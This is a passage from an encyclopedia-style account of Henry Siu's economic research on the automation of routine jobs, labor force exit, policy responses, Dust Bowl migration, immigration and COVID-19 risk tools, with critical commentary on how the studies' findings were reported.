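Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu then tested whether automation could produce these changes in a model where people choose their occupation and whether to work. In the model, better automation technology replaces routine labor and makes routine work less attractive. People can respond by taking non-routine manual jobs or by not working, but the model does not easily produce enough of both responses.

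If non-routine manual work pays better after automation, many former routine workers will take it, but the higher pay also attracts people who were not working, which holds non-employment down. If pay for non-routine manual work falls along with routine pay, more people stop working, and fewer routine workers have a reason to switch to it. In the United States, however, non-routine manual employment and non-employment had both risen.

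The three economists concluded that the model accounted for a "relatively small portion" of the fall in routine employment and the rise in the other two. Other forces, such as trade or changes in what people want from work, may have caused much of the change, or the model may leave out something about how automation affects workers. The published abstract attributes the result to "this standard model", which leaves both possibilities open.

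### Classifying workers by machine learning

Siu and Jaimovich returned to the problem with two economists based in Israel, Itay Saporta-Eksten and Yaniv Yedid-Levi. In their 2020 paper, the four called the earlier study's reliance on groups chosen in advance "a major shortcoming" and replaced those groups with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

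They trained the method on CPS data from 1984 to 1989 to predict people's occupation from their age, education, sex and race. They applied it to people aged 25 to 64 in later years to see what those with the characteristics of 1980s routine workers were doing. Because it could not reliably separate routine workers from non-routine manual ones, they combined the two into a "low-skill" type and called everyone predicted to hold a non-routine cognitive job "high-skill". The method correctly classified 83 percent of men in low-skill occupations but only 63 percent of men in non-routine cognitive jobs, so they corrected the totals for its known errors.

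| Low-skill men | 1989 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In routine jobs | 67% | 57% |
| In non-routine manual jobs | 11% | 15% |
| Out of the labor force | 17% | 24% |
| Unemployed | 5% | 4% |

The fraction of these men in routine jobs fell by ten points, or about 16 percent. Roughly two-thirds of that shift was out of the labor force and one-third was into non-routine manual work. Almost none of the men moved up into non-routine cognitive jobs. The pattern for low-skill women was similar but began around 2001. By 2017 the fraction of them in routine jobs had fallen from 39 to 30 percent, while the fraction out of the labor force had risen from 34 to 40 percent.

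Education was the strongest predictor, but the low-skill type shrank from 65 to 52 percent of men as education levels rose. The men who remained in it may therefore have had worse prospects than their predecessors for reasons unrelated to automation. Jaimovich and colleagues checked for this with two surveys that had tested young people's cognitive ability. Among men of about 30 with fairly low scores, routine employment also fell by 16 percent, but the shift was split about evenly between leaving the labor force and non-routine manual work. So the decline does not depend on defining the group by education, but the two-thirds figure is less certain, especially for younger men.

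The method also keeps the usual definition of routine jobs. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* published an objection that repairing appliances, which Jaimovich and Siu count as routine manual work, is not routine. This makes it harder to conclude that all these jobs declined because machines could follow the same instructions, but it does not undermine the employment pattern. Gaggl and Kaufmann found that mechanics' employment moved with that of other routine workers even when they ignored job tasks.

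### Who gains from automation in the 2020 model

The four economists built a general equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and people's choices all adjust to one another. Low-skill people differ in how good they are at routine and non-routine manual work. They take the better option, or leave the labor force if neither is worth more to them than a fixed government transfer. High-skill people all do non-routine cognitive work and own all the firms. Output is

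$$Y = K^{\gamma}\,Y_{M}^{\eta(1-\gamma)}\left[(1-\alpha)\,Y_{C}^{\varsigma} + \alpha\left(X^{\nu} + Y_{R}^{\nu}\right)^{\varsigma/\nu}\right]^{(1-\eta)(1-\gamma)/\varsigma},$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings, $X$ is automation capital, and $Y_R$, $Y_M$ and $Y_C$ are routine, non-routine manual and non-routine cognitive labor. The parameters $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set how much each input contributes.

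The exponents $\nu$ and $\varsigma$ determine who gains from cheaper machines. With the chosen value $\nu = 0.46$, the elasticity of substitution between automation capital and routine labor is $1/(1-0.46) \approx 1.9$, so firms readily replace one with the other. With $\varsigma = -1.1$, the elasticity between that pair and cognitive labor is only about 0.5, so cheaper machines make cognitive workers more valuable.

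Jaimovich and colleagues represented automation by the price of information and communication technology, which fell by about two-thirds between 1989 and 2017. In the model this raises output by 12 percent and reduces the fraction of low-skill people in routine jobs by 7.85 percent, about half the fall in the data. They measured each group's welfare by the equivalent percentage change in its consumption:

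- Routine workers who stay in routine jobs lose 6.5 percent.
- Routine workers who leave the labor force lose 4 percent.
- Routine workers who switch to non-routine manual jobs lose 1 percent.
- People already in non-routine manual jobs gain 5 percent.
- High-skill workers gain almost 23 percent.

The newer model explains half of the decline, but this result is not directly comparable with the "relatively small portion" explained in 2017. In the newer model, Jaimovich and colleagues chose $\nu$ and $\varsigma$ partly to match the observed split between leaving the labor force and switching to manual work. The earlier model had failed to reproduce this trade-off, but because the newer one was fitted to it, the match is not evidence that automation caused the split. The gain for high-skill workers also depends partly on the assumption that they own every firm.

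### Five policies compared

They used the model to compare five policies, each starting from the economy after automation. The figures here come from the April 2020 version of the paper. The journal article, *The macroeconomics of automation* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2021), covers the same two broad types of policy, retraining and redistribution.

Retraining improves non-participants' ability to do non-routine manual work enough to return low-skill labor force participation to its 1989 level. Reaching the same target through more generous unemployment insurance takes an extra payment of about $420 a month. The other three policies give each recipient the same amount through a universal basic income, a transfer to people outside the labor force, or a tax cut that reduces low-skill workers' income tax rate from 13.7 percent to zero. A higher income tax on high-skill workers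 covers any extra cost.

| | Retraining | Unemployment insurance | Basic income | Transfers to non-participants | Progressive taxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (%) | +1.0 | −0.1 | −10.4 | −10.0 | +0.3 |
| Low-skill people out of the labor force (points) | −2.2 | −2.2 | +5.8 | +15.1 | −5.2 |
| Tax rate on high-skill workers (points) | −1.5 | −0.5 | +35.2 | +25.0 | +10.0 |
| Welfare of those who stay in routine jobs (%) | +1.2 | +1.8 | +6.2 | +3.5 | +10.1 |
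| Welfare of those who stay in non-routine manual jobs (%) | −3.3 | +2.4 | +7.4 | +3.2 | +10.8 |
| Welfare of those who stay out of the labor force (%) | 0 | 0 | +34.1 | +34.7 | 0 |
| Welfare of high-skill workers (%) | +2.0 | +0.1 | −21.9 | −23.0 | −5.0 |

Retraining raises participants' welfare by 9 percent but hurts people already in non-routine manual jobs, because the newcomers compete with them and push their wages down by 4 percent. About 3 percent of the population retrains, yet non-participation falls by only 2.2 percentage points because some of the existing workers leave the labor force. These results exclude the cost of the training. Jaimovich and colleagues estimated that the program would pay for itself if the cost per participant were less than about a third of output per person, but they doubted whether it could work on such a scale.

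More generous unemployment insurance draws people into the labor force because only participants can claim it. It also strengthens workers' bargaining position, which raises wages but makes firms create fewer jobs. The two effects on output nearly cancel out. No group loses, but people who stay out of the labor force gain nothing, and workers who stay in routine jobs recover only about a quarter of what they lost to automation.

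Basic income does much more for the poorest and is far more expensive. The tax rate on high-skill workers rises from about 27 to 62 percent, and they work 14 percent less. This makes low-skill workers less productive, because the two kinds of labor complement each other, and routine wages fall by 7 percent. In a simplified version of the model without this loss of productivity, a basic income increases labor force participation, so most of the harm to the economy comes from how the government pays for it.

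The choice of tax is therefore decisive. In the model, firms can deduct all their investment and hiring costs before paying tax on profits, so a higher profit tax would not discourage either. Jaimovich and colleagues nevertheless kept that tax fixed and raised only the tax on high-skill labor. Funding a basic income partly from profits would have reduced output less. They also held the payment per recipient constant rather than the total budget, so paying everyone was bound to look more expensive than paying only the few people who are unemployed.

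Progressive taxation does best for low-skill people who work. It more than makes up for what routine workers lost to automation and leaves output almost unchanged, while high-skill workers keep most of their gains. It gives nothing to people who remain out of the labor force, although most of the shift away from routine work was into that group. Whether it is better than a basic income depends largely on how much weight one gives to people who do not work.

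All these comparisons are between economies that have fully adjusted. They leave out the adjustment years, when a worker who has lost a routine job may be searching for another, so they probably understate the harm from automation and the value of temporary help.

### Women, men and social skills

Siu, Cortes and Jaimovich also studied the top of the labor market, where demand for workers had grown. *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2018) found that this growth had not helped both sexes equally. Employment outcomes for high-skilled men had worsened since 1980 (Jaimovich, 2018, in the policy brief *The end of men*), while women had gained a larger share of high-paying cognitive jobs. In the later machine-learning results, the fraction of high-skill-type men in non-routine cognitive jobs also fell, from 99 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 2017.

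The three economists argued that high-paying occupations increasingly required social skills, and that this raised demand for women in them. Using data on individual occupations, they found that social skills had become more important in these jobs relative to others. According to UBS Center's *The end of men*, this accounts for a significant part of the rise in women's share of good jobs over 40 years.

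Less discrimination could also have brought more women into these jobs, but it would not by itself explain why social skills came to earn a higher return. The wages of both men and women suggested that demand for these skills was growing. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu continued this line of work in a 2023 article on the growing importance of social tasks in high-paying occupations.

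## Other research and public statements on automation

### Dust Bowl migrants

While researching routine jobs, Siu also studied an earlier group of displaced workers, those who left the Dust Bowl. Drought and wind erosion ruined farms in this part of the Southern Great Plains in the 1930s, and John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* made the flight to California famous. But economists had no representative data that followed individuals through the decade. They relied mainly on a 1940 census question about where people had lived in 1935, which misses about 71 percent of the moves that Siu and Jason Long, an economist at Wheaton College, later found.

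Long and Siu (2018), in *Refugees from Dust and Shrinking Land*, studied the 20 counties in Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas that the US Soil Conservation Service had identified as the country's worst area of wind erosion. Student assistants searched the census records by hand for men aged 16 to 60, matching them by name, race, and state and year of birth. They traced 4,210 men from these counties between 1930 and 1940, and another 2,090 between 1920 and 1930. Long and Siu compared these men with two national samples.

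| | 1920s | 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Dust Bowl men who moved to another county | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Other US men who moved to another county | 36.5% | 28.9% |
| Dust Bowl men who left the 20 counties | 38.4% | 45.6% |
| People who moved into the 20 counties, relative to the starting population | 47.3% | 15.5% |
| Dust Bowl movers who went to California | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Other US movers who went to California | 4.7% | 7.5% |

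Dust Bowl men moved much more often than other Americans, but this was also true in the 1920s, when harvests were good. The population of the 20 counties fell from 120,859 to 97,606 mainly because newcomers stopped arriving. It would still have fallen, to 106,308, if people had left at the 1920s rate, but it would have grown to 136,079 if people had arrived at the 1920s rate. Siu and his co-authors found a similar pattern in routine jobs, which shrank mostly because fewer people entered them.

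Most migrants stayed fairly close to home. About 63 percent of those who changed county remained in the same four states, and the median move was 300 miles. Farmers were less likely to leave than any other occupational group. Marriage or young children made men elsewhere less likely to move, but made no difference in the Dust Bowl. Migrants suffered no lasting harm in the labor market compared with those who stayed, and farmers gained by leaving. Long and Siu found little sign that the two groups had differed before the move, which makes this comparison more credible.

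False matches between census records can look like moves and exaggerate migration. This matters less for comparisons between samples, since similar errors should affect all of them. The choice of counties is a bigger limitation. Long and Siu cite James Gregory's estimate that at least 315,000 people moved from the Southern Plains to California in the 1930s. That is more than twice the population of the 20 counties, so most of the "Okies" in California must have come from elsewhere in the region.

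### High-skilled immigration and automation

In *High-Skilled Immigration, STEM Employment, and Nonroutine-Biased Technical Change*, Jaimovich and Siu (2018) found that high-skilled immigration had slightly helped routine workers between 1980 and 2010. Many immigrants with degrees work in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and some of the technology they develop replaces routine labor. The finding comes from a general equilibrium model that accounts for this effect.

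They used the 1980 census and the 2010 American Community Survey to measure how much immigration had changed the high-skilled workforce. Among workers with at least four years of college, the foreign-born share rose from 7.8 to 16.8 percent overall and from 12.2 to 28.6 percent in STEM jobs. Foreign-born graduates also became more likely to choose STEM work, while the fraction of native-born graduates who did so stayed at 7.6 percent. Differences in age, sex, marital status and postgraduate education do not explain this. Changes in fields of study or visa types might, but the census has no data on them.

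In the model, high-skilled people work either as innovators, who create technology that replaces routine labor, or as managers, who make routine labor more productive. Most of the immigrants become managers. By 2010 their arrival has increased the number of managers by about 20 percent and lowered managers' pay, while routine employment and wages have risen a little.

Immigration has only a small effect on innovation at first, because foreign-born workers made up just 12.2 percent of innovators in 1980. Even if the number of high-skilled immigrants had doubled at once, the growth rate of new ideas would have risen from 2 percent a year to only

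$$2\% \times (1 + 0.122) \approx 2.2\%.$$

The balance changes later because ideas accumulate faster than the number of managers grows. Jaimovich and Siu extended the calculation to 2070, assuming that high-skilled immigration kept growing at its old pace and that innovation kept replacing routine work. In their projection, routine employment and wages begin to fall around 2035, and by 2070 the ratio of routine to managerial pay is about a third of its 1980 level. They regarded this as an upper bound and cautioned that innovation might not keep favoring non-routine work for another sixty years.

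Wage inequality rose in the United States after 1980, so the result means only that it would have risen slightly more without the additional immigration. The result depends on treating every high-skilled worker who does not innovate as a manager who raises the productivity of routine workers. If many of these high-skilled workers do work that has little to do with routine jobs, routine workers gain less.

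### The pandemic: reopening businesses and schools

In the spring of 2020, governments had to decide which businesses could reopen. Réka Gustafson of the BC Centre for Disease Control asked for economic analysis, and Siu joined a team that built a tool to compare the risks and benefits. The tool covered more than 300 occupations in over 100 industries, according to UBC News' *UBC economists create tool to measure COVID-19 risk in B.C. jobs* (2020). The team shared it with the British Columbia government. Siu said that very few other measures of risk also measured the reward.

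*A COVID Assessment Tool to Guide the Opening and Closing of Sectors* (Green, Simard-Duplain and Siu, 2020) described a tool that let users judge the benefit of reopening a sector by its size, the jobs it had lost since February, or how much other sectors depended on it. The tool's risk index combined conditions at work, such as closeness to other people, with conditions outside work, such as crowded housing and commuting by public transit. Restaurant managers, for example, scored higher than cooks or servers because they were in constant contact with kitchen staff, servers and customers.

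The team had no direct data on how the virus spread in each occupation, so they used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a common cause behind traits that vary together, to weight each trait. They then checked the index against ten years of influenza data and found it was related to flu illness. This supports using the index to rank occupations, but the weights are based on how the traits vary together and may not match how much each one contributes to infection. Yang, Bonikowska and Frenette report that Statistics Canada later updated the tool and offered it through custom tabulations.

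In *The Distribution of COVID-19 Related Risks* (Baylis, Beauregard and colleagues, 2020), Siu and 12 other economists also used the tool to study who had borne the risks of the pandemic. They found that Canadian women had lost more employment than men because they were more concentrated in occupations with a high risk of infection. Workers with little education faced about the same risk of infection as highly educated workers but lost far more employment. Using a rough calculation, the economists attributed most of this gap to less educated workers' lower chance of switching to work from home, which was related to living conditions such as crowded housing.

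Schools were a special case because closing them also keeps parents from working. In *COVID and the Economic Importance of In-Person K-12 Schooling*, Green, Karimirad and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of the Canadian economy depended on schools in this way. They used the 2016 census to find what fraction of each industry's labor income went to parents who would have to look after children aged 5 to 17 if schools closed. They counted all the income of working single parents, half of each parent's income in two-earner couples, and none in couples where one parent was already at home. They applied these fractions to the labor income in the 2015 national accounts.

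Schools directly produced 2.5 percent of Canada's GDP, and the parents' work produced another 8.9 percent. Together they made up 11.5 percent after rounding, more than any broad sector except real estate. If only the lower-paid parent in each two-earner couple stays home, the total is 8.5 percent. Both totals assume that these parents cannot work at all while schools are closed. If they could work at half their usual productivity, the 11.5 percent estimate would fall to almost 7 percent.

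Green and colleagues also measured each sector's centrality, which reflects how much other sectors rely on it directly and through their suppliers:

$$v = \frac{1}{J}(I-A)^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \frac{1}{J}(I + A + A^2 + \cdots)\mathbf{1}.$$

Here $v$ is the vector of centralities for the $J$ sectors, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ of $A$ is the share of its revenue that sector $j$ spends on sector $k$'s output. The term $A$ captures direct purchases, $A^2$ purchases through one intermediate supplier, and later terms longer chains.

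By the usual measure, schools ranked 82nd of 98 sectors because other industries buy almost nothing from them. Green and colleagues then added an imaginary sector that used schooling to supply parents' labor to every industry, and schools rose to first. That rank depends largely on the assumption that the imaginary sector buys only schooling. In a more cautious estimate that let all workers, with or without children, use goods and services from every sector, schools ranked 13th.

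### What Siu has said about automation

In April 2015, Siu and Jaimovich presented their recession research to a wider audience in *Jobless Recoveries*, a report for Third Way, a center-left US think tank. They warned that the falling unemployment rate made the recovery look stronger than it was. Unemployment had dropped from almost 10 percent to below 6 percent by December 2014, but only 59.2 percent of adults had jobs, a slightly smaller share than when the recession ended in June 2009. Many people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. Retirement did not fully explain this, because the share of people aged 25 to 54 outside the labor force had also risen, from 17.1 to 19.2 percent.

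Siu and Jaimovich blamed technology for the disappearance of routine jobs. General Motors installed its first spot-welding robot at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, in 1969, and word processors later replaced typing pools. Over 30 years, the United States had lost about 2 million production jobs, a fifth of the total, while the working-age population had grown by 40 percent. These examples illustrate the argument but do not rule out other causes, such as trade. The two economists also stressed that office jobs had followed the same pattern as factory jobs.

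Siu's best-known public remark appeared in a *Wall Street Journal* article by Lauren Weber about his 2016 working paper with Cortes and Jaimovich. He called the disappearance of routine jobs and the growing number of prime-age Americans without work "two sides of the same coin". UBC News' *Routine jobs are disappearing* (2017) noted the coverage on January 4, 2017, and Low (2017) reposted the article. The article also reported that labor force participation had fallen from 67.3 percent in 2000 to 62.7 percent in November 2016. That rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, including retirees, so it is a poor measure of the prime-age decline Siu described.

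Cortes and colleagues attributed only a small part of the changes to automation alone, but some accounts went further. Boing Boing, a culture and technology website, wrote that the study had proved a causal link: "Robots don't just co-occur with unemployment, they cause it." In his remark, Siu connected the loss of routine jobs with falling employment but did not say how much of either was due to robots.

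The paper also came up in a debate about taxing robots, after the front-runner in the French Socialist primary proposed such a tax. According to UBC News' *A robot tax is a bad idea* (2017), a Bloomberg story cited the paper as finding that people who lost routine jobs stopped working or took lower-paid ones. That summary is too strong, because the study did not follow individuals. If the study's estimate of automation's effect is right, a tax that slowed automation would have prevented only a small part of the decline in routine work.

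Josh Zumbrun of the *Wall Street Journal* reported Siu and Jaimovich's finding that all US job growth over the last two recessions and recoveries had come from non-routine work. Equitable Growth excerpted his article. The *Chicago Tribune* also cited their research in a story about office jobs, according to UBC News' *Automation is hitting office jobs in Chicago* (2017).

In November 2017, Siu gave a more balanced view in an interview with the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*. UBC News' *Rise of the robots* (2017) quoted him as saying that robots take people's jobs but also create new ones, and that people who lose their jobs need "the flexibility and skills to adapt". His 2020 research suggests that adapting is hard, since almost none of the low-skill men it studied had moved up into non-routine cognitive work.

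In November 2017, Siu and Jaimovich wrote a paper on automation and the middle class for the first conference of the Brookings Institution's Future of the Middle Class Initiative. Siu returned to the subject in a talk on technological progress and the future of middle-class workers, which the Vancouver School of Economics announced in an undated notice.

### AI and non-routine cognitive work

Siu's main papers on automation use data that end by 2017, before generative AI came into wide use. As of December 2025, the latest article IDEAS listed for him was the 2023 one on social tasks.

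In his 2020 model with Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and Yedid-Levi, high-skill workers gain the most from automation because it makes their labor more valuable. AI that can do non-routine cognitive work could replace some of that labor, which would shrink their gains or turn them into losses. The model does not include such AI, so its results are of little use for predicting how AI will affect managers and professionals.

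Deming, Ong and Summers, who studied more recent years, found in 2025 that highly paid US occupations had grown. This makes a large overall decline in non-routine cognitive work by then unlikely, but growth in the whole group could hide losses in particular occupations or among new graduates. Their figures also do not isolate the effect of AI, and they predate the systems released in 2026.
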